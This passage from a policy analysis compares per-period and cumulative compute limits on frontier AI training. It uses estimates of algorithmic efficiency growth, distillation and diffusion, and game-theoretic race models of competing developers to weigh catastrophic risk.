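So far we have assumed that the developer learns only from its own research. But other people also publish better methods, which let the same amount of compute produce more capability. Researchers measure this progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. At 3× a year, matching a model that takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

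The best-known estimate is about 3× a year. It dates from 2024, covers models from 2012 to 2023, and counts only pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about 3×, but for inference, based on the prices of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

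Other recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average gives about 60×. Its overall forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

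Anson Ho reviews this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next. The data are thin because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to cover long periods. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, had similar ability and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies a gain of 5¹² a year. Statistical models avoid such outliers but depend on assumptions that may be wrong. One critic argued that the true rate could be nine times slower than a figure Ho had helped to produce.

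This spread matters a great deal for a fixed limit. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and that a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴, as the MIRI draft would. The margin is a factor of a thousand. How long it lasts is simple arithmetic:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 2× | 3× | 10× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

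Outside progress also changes how the designs compare, because it makes later compute worth more than earlier compute. In the earlier example of 10²⁷ FLOP over five years, if efficiency improves by a steady 3× a year, a developer under the per-period limit uses 2×10²⁶ FLOP a year, worth a total of about 2.4×10²⁸ FLOP at first-year efficiency. A developer that can bank its allowance, and has enough chips to use it all in year five, gets the equivalent of 8.1×10²⁸ FLOP. One that borrows and spends it all in year one gets only 10²⁷ FLOP. The per-period limit is tighter than both cumulative limits here, because unused allowance lapses before it can gain value.

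### Do the algorithms need compute too?

These calculations assume that efficiency improves at the same pace however tight the limit is. That may be wrong, since researchers need compute to find and test new methods.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examined the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he went to the paper that introduced it. When that paper gave enough detail, he added up the FLOP for every model trained in it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those needed a lot of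 hardware to test.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, half the hardware that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

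However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5× a year. If that growth continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will require about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

His figures could be off in either direction. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so the real amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute would have been more careful with it, and might have looked for different innovations. The sample also excludes secret methods and everything after pretraining.

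More importantly, the count gives every innovation equal weight. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature survey by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a cap that allows half of the innovations could still block much more than half of the progress.

A cap may also shrink the benefit of widely known innovations, because some of them help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to this switch and one other scale-dependent change, a better balance between model size and the amount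 of training data.

The figures in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imply that efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, given how compute actually grew. If training runs had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155×. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (a little under 2× a year) instead of every seven. On this view, a hard cap on training runs limits capability for longer than the usual estimates imply, and there is less need to also restrict research.

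A government will therefore also struggle to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. Forethought applies this argument to *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. At large scales, even a clumsy version of a good idea beats the old method by a wide margin, so researchers would be unlikely to miss it.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive at best. The experiments behind it stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier scale extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out later training stages, where much of the recent progress has happened. Ho points out that capability rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily. A regulator who caps training runs should probably expect the cap to erode more slowly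 than today's headline rates suggest, but couldn't safely plan on a rate as low as 2× a year.

### Capability that others have paid for

A developer can also gain capability by building on someone else's model, for instance through distillation. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Unless the rule also counts the teacher's compute, most of the compute used to produce the new model falls outside the limit.

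Ho notes, however, that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't make higher ones reachable within that budget. Distillation mainly helps weaker developers catch up when a limit binds everyone. But if some developers are exempt or outside the treaty, others can distill their models and exceed the capability the limit was meant to allow.

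In the current market, capability depends only loosely on a company's own compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading systems on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Such results can overstate capability, because developers can train specifically for benchmarks. Besides distillation, developers can also catch up by using published research and their own ideas.

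Gan represents all such spreading of ideas with one extra term in the follower's equation,

δ × (F − F_B),

where F_B is the follower's capability and δ is about 0.106. Each month the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, whatever compute it uses. We can apply this to the developer that exhausted its 30 units at F = 0.34. If a leader had stopped at F = 1, diffusion alone would carry the developer to about 0.82 within a year. Gan fitted δ to a scenario and didn't measure it, so the speed is only illustrative. But no limit on the developer's own compute, however strict, touches this term.

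Anyone who obtains published or stolen weights avoids even that delay. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. *The Closing Window* points out that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a budget far too small to train a frontier model may be ample for modifying one. Users can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer, which uses compute that a limit on training alone doesn't count.

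### Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

The obvious response to this erosion is to keep tightening the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that any fixed threshold will soon be outdated and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly. It cites the EU, where the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation.

The regulator would have to know how fast to lower the limit. If it lowers the limit by 3× a year while efficiency improves by 10×, the capability that the limit permits keeps rising, and after three years the limit is 37 times too loose. If it lowers the limit by 10× a year while efficiency improves by 3×, after three years the limit is 37 times too strict and catches models that were harmless when the rule began. Both rates are well within the range of current estimates of efficiency growth.

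As a limit falls, it also applies to smaller and smaller computers. A limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by 3× a year would be about 4×10²¹ FLOP after five years, which one H100 at 40% utilisation can perform in four months. If the limit fell by 10× a year instead, the same chip could reach it in 29 days by the end of year three. Inspectors can find data centres with thousands of chips, but they cannot visit everyone who owns a single chip. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if algorithms kept improving unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

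Political pressure is likely to favor raising a cap even as better algorithms call for lowering it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A cap at either level would block more developers every year, and they would ask the regulator to raise it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 critique of reporting rules, argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to find efficient methods. A binding cap would give them a much stronger reason.

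How much a regulator can tighten a limit later depends on the type of limit. The regulator can cut next year's allowance under a per-period limit, or slow the schedule of a rising cumulative limit. Under a fixed cumulative limit, it can only reduce the compute a developer hasn't used yet. If the developer used its whole allowance in the first year, the regulator has nothing left to cut, and the models the developer trained still exist.

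A regulator could avoid guessing how fast efficiency will improve by tying the limit to capability. One way is to count effective compute, which is actual FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain over some reference method. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses this and tests of finished models as alternatives to plain training compute. But if gains depend on scale, the multiplier changes with the size of the training run and the choice of reference. Companies also keep many of their efficiency improvements secret.

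Tests measure capability more directly than compute does, but the developer has to train the model before testing it. If the model turns out to exceed the limit, deleting it may not reassure rivals. *The Closing Window* argues that a country might be unable to prove to them that it had destroyed every copy, even if it had.

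## How do competing developers behave under each limit?

A developer without rivals gets the most capability out of a compute budget by using it slowly, but competing developers also have to worry about who is ahead in the meantime, because customers and investors tend to favour the leader.

### Two equal developers

In a made-up example, developers A and B both start with nothing and may each use 10 units of compute in total. Every year they share a market worth 100 in proportion to the compute each has used so far. If both use 5 units a year for two years, each earns 50 in both years. If A instead uses all 10 units in year one while B uses 5, A earns 66.7 that year. In year two B uses its other 5 units and catches up, so they earn 50 each. Over the two years, A earns 16.7 more than if it had used 5 units a year.

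B can work this out too. Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more in year one by using more compute, and its running total in year two is 10 either way. So both developers front-load their compute. Each then earns 50 in both years, the same as if both had gone slowly, but they reach their maximum a year earlier.

A limit of 5 units a year prevents the early rush, but it lets each developer pass a total of 10 units in year three unless the regulator cuts the allowance to zero. A cumulative limit that rises to 10 units and stops there prevents both the early rush and the later growth.

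| Most compute a developer can have used by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cumulative limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Per-period limit of 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Rising cumulative limit that stops at 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Diminishing returns weaken the incentive to front-load. Suppose the developers share the market in proportion to their accumulated research input, and each year's input rises with the square root of that year's compute, as in Gan's capability equation. A uses 10 units in year one and gets 3.16 units of research input, while B uses 5 units in each of the two years and gets 2.24 each time. A earns 58.6 in year one but only 41.4 in year two, and B stays ahead after that.

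Each developer now does best by using most of its compute at the start rather than all of it. If the market lasts two years, each developer in equilibrium uses about 8.5 of its 10 units in year one. Equilibrium here means a pair of plans where neither developer would gain by changing its plan alone. If the market lasts longer, each uses less in year one. We should therefore expect developers that need revenue or new investment soon to front-load the most.

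The limits also differ in whether a developer that slows down voluntarily can catch up. Suppose both rules allow 5 more units each year, and A pauses in year two to investigate a safety problem. Under the per-period limit, A has used 10 units to B's 15 by the end of year three and cannot close the gap while B keeps using its full allowance. Under the rising cumulative limit, A can use 10 units in year three and draw level, if it has enough chips. Pausing sets a developer back less when it can save its unused allowance, so developers may be more willing to pause. But B also knows that A could use its saved allowance in a surge at any time.

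### A leader and a follower

Developers have rarely used the same amount of compute when a limit takes effect. Suppose a leader has used 60 units and a follower 30, and a regulator caps each developer's total compute, including past use, at 100. The leader can use 40 more units and the follower 70. If each uses 10 units a year, the leader reaches the limit after four years and then waits three more while the follower catches up.

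With an equal yearly limit of 10 units and no limit on the total, the leader has 100 units after four years and the follower has 70. After ten years they have 160 and 130. The gap stays at 30 units for as long as the rule lasts, but it shrinks relative to both totals as they grow. In the proportional market, the follower's share would rise from 33.3% at the start to 41.2% after four years and 44.8% after ten. Under the common total limit, it would reach 50% after seven years.

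A cumulative limit leads to parity only if it counts compute used before the rule. If the regulator instead gives both developers 40 new units, they end at 100 and 70, and the gap remains, as it does under a yearly limit. A capability limit also leads to parity, probably sooner, because the follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover.

A follower will usually prefer a common total that counts past compute, and a leader will usually prefer equal yearly limits. But both will compare any rule with what they expect without one. A leader that expects a richer rival to overtake it might accept parity, and a follower that expects to overtake the leader might reject both rules. The leader may also give up some of its advantage if the rule removes enough danger, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. A possible compromise is to set unequal totals, such as 120 and 60, which would preserve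 the leader's two-to-one ratio.

One objection to equal yearly limits is that they protect incumbents. A new company that starts from zero would stay 60 units behind the leader, and could overtake it only by getting more capability from each unit. A common total is more open to newcomers, provided they can get the chips and the money, though incumbents would still keep the customers and staff they gained while they were ahead. In the models below, extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. A limit may therefore reduce risk partly by keeping newcomers out, and a regulator might have to choose between safety and an open market.

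### A prize for arriving first

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the speed of competing developers with the speed they would choose under a common rule. Three developers climb the capability index from 0 to 1. Each chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest for customers. One of them then wins a commercial prize, with a probability that depends on everyone's arrival dates:

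pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ).

Here Tₙ is developer n's arrival date in months, the sum covers all the developers, and κ sets how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of κ = 0.075, a developer that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

A catastrophe at any one of the three developers destroys the payoff for all of them. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, and it has two parts. State hazard accrues for as long as a system of a given capability exists, and step hazard accrues with each advance in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both. Developers that go slower therefore have more knowledge at each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to state hazard.

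Each developer maximises

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, Π is the prize, and B is the value each developer keeps even if it loses the contest. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's total value.

Arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a developer's payoff, with 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Each of the three developers produces a third of the industry's hazard, so if one slows down alone, the total falls by only a third as much as if all three had slowed down. A developer will therefore accept a month's delay on its own only if the same delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and their odds of winning don't change, so a 0.25% cut in hazard is enough.

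| Situation | Research share | Months to F = 1 | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
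| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These results come from Gan, except the 37 months, which follows from the arrival formula in the previous section. The 18 months and 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ to make racing developers put 50% of their compute into research, so that share isn't evidence that real developers race this hard. The model shows that impatience and the uncounted hazard cannot explain such a fast race without a strong contest for the prize.

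Removing the contest eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or 91%. If developers already count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither percentage measures the contest's importance alone. Shrinking the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, with κ unchanged, also reduces research to 8.4% of compute and risk to 49%.

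The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, leaving out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. Its research share of 0.06% is therefore not a recommendation for society. Competitors who agree to slow down may also violate antitrust law. Gan would distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

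### More developers, or one that holds back

Each developer races harder when there are more developers, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and produces a smaller part of the hazard. The second effect depends on Gan's assumption that a fixed amount of hazard is split among the developers. If each additional developer instead adds its own hazard, the research share can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

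One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%, and risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut. If it cuts its share to 10%, the others lower theirs only to 46%, and risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the cut. In Gan's model, small restraint by one developer slows the others if the prize is large compared with what losers keep, and speeds them up if the prize is small. The main calibration lies exactly on the boundary between these cases.

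Requiring every developer to do more safety research lowers risk, but developers respond by going faster. If each must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racers put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and risk falls to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits, to lower risk without slowing the race.

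If developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would expose it to the full hazard it created. Real open-source releases are delayed and leave some work private. They would also help developers outside the agreement, which is the leak through diffusion described earlier.

### What limits do in this contest

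In Gan's main case, any common cap between 0.06% and 50% of compute would bind. Every developer would still want to go faster, so each would use its full share, and they would all arrive at the same time with the same odds as before. Lowering the cap from 10% to 5% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 52% to 40%.

Gan doesn't model cumulative budgets. But as the previous section showed, a developer with a fixed budget does best by using it evenly, and a developer that goes at full speed may never reach F = 1. Only the arrival date matters in this contest, so developers have no reason to front-load. They did have a reason in the two-developer market, which rewarded them each year for being ahead. Real developers probably care about both the final prize and being ahead along the way. A company that must raise money every year has more reason to front-load than a government project that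 only cares about who finishes first.

### Where the calibration fails

Gan's results depend on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, slowing down only adds months of exposure to risk, so developers would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. The benefit of a limit on speed therefore depends heavily on whether anyone does useful safety research in the extra time.

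The calibration also fails if the climb from F = 0 to F = 1 takes less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of κ then makes 50% research an equilibrium. A shorter climb spreads the same 75% risk over fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous. With an 18-month climb, an extra month cuts hazard by 10.8% through added knowledge and adds 2.6% through exposure. With a nine-month climb, the figures are 11.0% and 6.4%, so the delay helps much less. Developers still race in this case, putting 95% of their compute into research if κ stays at 0.075.

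The model fails in a different way when the assumed danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push developers past 50% research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, below that threshold. The comparison isn't exact because the surveys don't assume full-speed development, and Gan argues that the probability under that assumption should be higher. At a full-speed probability of 25%, the model still works, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of that reduction if it is done first and 20% if it is done second.

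The calibration also fails if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total, or if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, instead of the 40% Gan assumes. The model fixes each developer's research share for the whole climb, so developers cannot respond to a rival that pulls ahead halfway.

### Where two firms would stop by themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor did too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two firms to study why.

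Each firm advances its technology at a speed of one until it stops for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can occur at hazard rate λ, which depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

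Let g be the proportional rate at which advancing raises a firm's profit if its rival does not advance. Continuing for a moment raises all the firm's future profits at the rate g but risks losing them at the rate λ. When the firms are level, advancing alone raises a firm's expected profits only while g exceeds λ.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where g falls to λ, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. At least one firm will go as far as a monopolist would, meaning a firm whose rival never advances from its starting point. In the model, a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

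In one of their examples, an advance enlarges the firm's potential income at a rate of 0.3 and, when the firms are level, wins market share at a rate of 0.5. So g is 0.8. If the hazard at technology level x is 0.2e^(0.4x), the upper bound is where

0.2e^(0.4x) = 0.8,

which gives x of about 3.5. The monopolist would stop at about 1.9. In general, the firms either stop one after the other below the upper bound or both go all the way to it. In this example both go to 3.5. They would stop at different points only if a lead won market share much faster, at a rate of about 0.9 or more instead of 0.5.

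### Slow news and low trust

Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business, and the disaster can still happen because the rival is still advancing. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If news is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually. They may still overshoot, since each would rather stop second, but the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

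Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler version in which the hazard is constant. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 0.1. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units, which is 15 times the average time until disaster. Even quite poor monitoring can therefore stop the race in this example if firms are certain that their rivals are rational.

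Doubt about the rival makes stopping much harder. In the next version of the model, each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. How the firms behave depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, because a firm that stopped would probably be left behind for good.
- With medium trust, both can stop immediately if each expects the other to, but they can also race forever.
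- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

The formulas give boundaries of about 9% and 17% when the average delay is two units. These percentages are low because the assumed hazard is high. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. But if the rival is the type that never stops, disaster is certain.

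Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it makes them better. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also encourages a firm to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, which can ruin a plan to stop together. The formulas show both effects for firms with 10% trust. At an average delay of two units, this counts as medium trust, and the firms can stop together. Between about 0.8 and 1.5 units, they always race forever. Below 0.8, each is willing to stop first. A regulator who improves monitoring only a little could therefore break an agreement that had worked.

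### Speed limits and capability limits in the same model

Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed at one and don't model any limits, but their model can be extended to include a speed limit. If both firms advance at speed v, continuing raises profits at the rate v × g.

If the hazard accrues with each advance, halving the speed of progress also halves the hazard per unit of time. Firms continue while v × g exceeds v × λ, so the speed, v, cancels out. They stop at the same technology level as before but take longer to reach it.

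If the hazard accrues per month of development and ends when development ends, firms continue while v × g exceeds λ. A speed limit then makes them stop earlier, because each month of development carries the same danger but earns them less. In the example above, halving the speed lowers the upper bound from 3.5 to 1.7, and at a quarter of the speed the firms would stop immediately.

This second result depends on the danger ending when firms stop. A dangerous system may still exist after firms stop improving it, as with Gan's state hazard. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that continues forever at its final level. If λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with technology and r is the discount rate, the upper bound is then the point where g falls to λ′/(r + λ). Both the gain from advancing and the permanent increase in danger are proportional to speed, so v cancels again. In the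 example, with a discount rate of 0.1, λ′/(r + λ) never exceeds 0.4 while g stays at 0.8 for level firms, so there is no upper bound with or without a speed limit.

A speed limit can also make slow monitoring less harmful, because a rival cannot get as far ahead before its competitors find out. In the simpler version with the constant hazard, halving the speed raises the longest tolerable average delay from 15 to 35 units if the hazard accrues per month and stops when development ends. If the hazard accrues with each advance, the longest tolerable delay stays at 15.

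Here v is the speed of capability growth. If the research elasticity is one half, as in Gan, a regulator would have to cut research compute to a quarter of its current level to halve v.

A capability limit changes the outcome only if it is below the level where the firms would otherwise stop. With perfect monitoring in the same example, both firms would stop at 3.5, so a limit of 2.5 binds and a limit of 5 has no effect. If slow news or low trust would make them race forever, any finite limit binds. An enforced capability limit is therefore most useful when firms cannot coordinate on their own. Each firm then no longer has to trust its rival to stop, but it does have to trust whoever enforces the limit.

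In this model, a fixed cumulative limit works like a capability limit because technology is the running total of past speed. In practice, compute and capability may correspond only loosely, as the previous section showed. Firms may also be able to vary their speed and restart after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh allow this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where the danger depends on how far capability exceeds a rising safety threshold.

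### When limiting resources increases the risk

The discussion so far has covered only how a limit affects the speed of research, but developers can also use the same chips for safety research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

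Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. When there are few, building AGI has a positive expected value for them, and more resources can make it safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, building AGI has a negative expected value, and more resources make it more dangerous. A cap on each firm's resources can therefore increase the risk from AGI in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one, although it delays AGI in both. The abstract gives no figure for the critical number, so we can't tell from it whether today's industry is above or below that number.

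Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* why firms would race towards something with a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment under uncertainty. It also finds that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first, much as a smaller prize slows the race in Gan's model.

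The same reasoning offers a less cynical explanation for why companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a firm may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The firm may also want to keep competitors out, so its support for a limit is weak evidence of either motive.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone. In their model, if a firm credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals may slow only part of the way, or even speed up, depending on the prize. Both agree that splitting an industry among more firms makes the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore also consider mergers and a cautious public project that would compete with private firms.

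Which resources a cap covers may matter as much as how strict it is. A limit on all compute, or on installed chips, forces a firm to choose between speed and safety. A limit on capability research alone leaves the firm free to use its other chips for safety, so it should avoid at least part of the problem in concentrated industries. But the regulator would have to tell capability research from safety research, a difficulty mentioned earlier.

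## Which limit reduces danger more?

A limit can change how fast developers advance, how far they go, or both. Whether this makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how much of the danger is step hazard and how much is state hazard. Step hazard comes with each advance, because nobody fully knows the properties of a stronger system until it exists. State hazard builds up for as long as developers have a system, since every month gives it another chance to act against their intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk", as Damon Binder notes in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*.

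Both kinds of hazard add up over time. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. This probability is about 10% when H is 0.1 and 63% when H is 1.

### Does waiting make each advance safer?

An invented example shows how the two limits compare when all the danger is step hazard. Each unit of capability carries a hazard of 0.01 at the start. Safety research then lowers this figure by a factor of e^(−0.25t), with t in years, or about 22% a year. Under a cumulative limit of 100 units, competing developers race to the limit in one year and stop. Under a per-period limit, they advance 20 units a year. The cumulative hazards are

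100 × 0.01 × ∫₀¹ e^(−0.25t) dt = 0.885 for the race, and

20 × 0.01 × ∫₀⁵ e^(−0.25t) dt = 0.571 for five years at 20 units a year.

| Rule | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative limit of 100, reached in one year | 0.885 | 59% |
| Per-period limit of 20, after five years | 0.571 | 43% |
| Per-period limit of 20, forever | 0.80 | 55% |
| Both limits together | 0.571 | 43% |

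After five years, developers have reached 100 units under every rule, but the slower ones took most of their steps later, when each step was safer. The per-period limit alone then lets them continue past 100, which adds danger, while combining it with the cumulative limit stops them there.

Without safety progress, going slowly loses its advantage. Racing to 100 units and using 20 units a year for five years both produce a cumulative hazard of 1.0 (63%). After ten years under the per-period limit, the hazard reaches 2.0 (86%) and continues to rise. In this example, a permanent per-period limit is safer than the cumulative limit only if the danger of each unit falls by more than 20% a year, and the assumed 22% is just above that threshold.

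Safety also has to improve with time, not just with capability. If developers learn to make systems safe only by studying each new one, the fiftieth unit would be equally hazardous whether they reached it in six months or three years, and the total hazard for 100 units would not depend on speed.

The example sets limits on capability, and the result can change if the limits are on compute. With Gan's research elasticity of one half, 100 units of compute yield √100 = 10 units of capability in a single year, but 5 × √20 = 22.4 if developers spread them evenly over five years. If each unit of capability starts with a hazard of 0.1, the race still has a cumulative hazard of 0.885, but the slower path now has 1.28 (72%) because it reaches more than twice as much capability. A regulator who wants a per-period compute limit to reduce danger may therefore also have to set a lower total.

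All these calculations assume that step hazard is proportional to speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes the case where each risky experiment carries the same danger however many others run at once, so doing the experiments sooner leaves the total danger unchanged. But hurried developers may test less, and several new systems may arrive before anyone understands the last one. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the danger from transitions if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

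Suppose the yearly hazard rises with the square of speed and equals 0.2 at 20 units a year. Reaching 100 units in five years at that speed still gives a cumulative hazard of 1.0, but reaching 100 in one year gives 5.0, which makes a catastrophe almost certain. In this case, a per-period limit would reduce danger even without any safety progress.

### Danger from systems that already exist

State hazard depends on how long people live with systems at each level. Suppose each unit of capability adds 0.001 to the yearly hazard for as long as it exists, again without safety progress. Under the cumulative limit, developers who race to 100 units average 50 during year one and 100 for the next four years, which gives a total hazard of 0.45 over five years. Under the per-period limit, developers who advance 20 units a year average 50 over the same five years, which gives a total of 0.25. The per-period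 limit has the lower total until about nine and a half years after the start. After that, its total is higher because its developers have gone far past 100 units.

This comparison assumes that the danger continues once developers reach 100. If reaching 100 ended the danger, perhaps because systems that capable could make the others safe, the race would accumulate only 0.05 before then, while the slower path would accumulate 0.25. People who expect a dangerous period to end in safety therefore have a reason to get through it quickly.

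Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this argument for technology in general. If the hazard δ depends only on the technology level A, then

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

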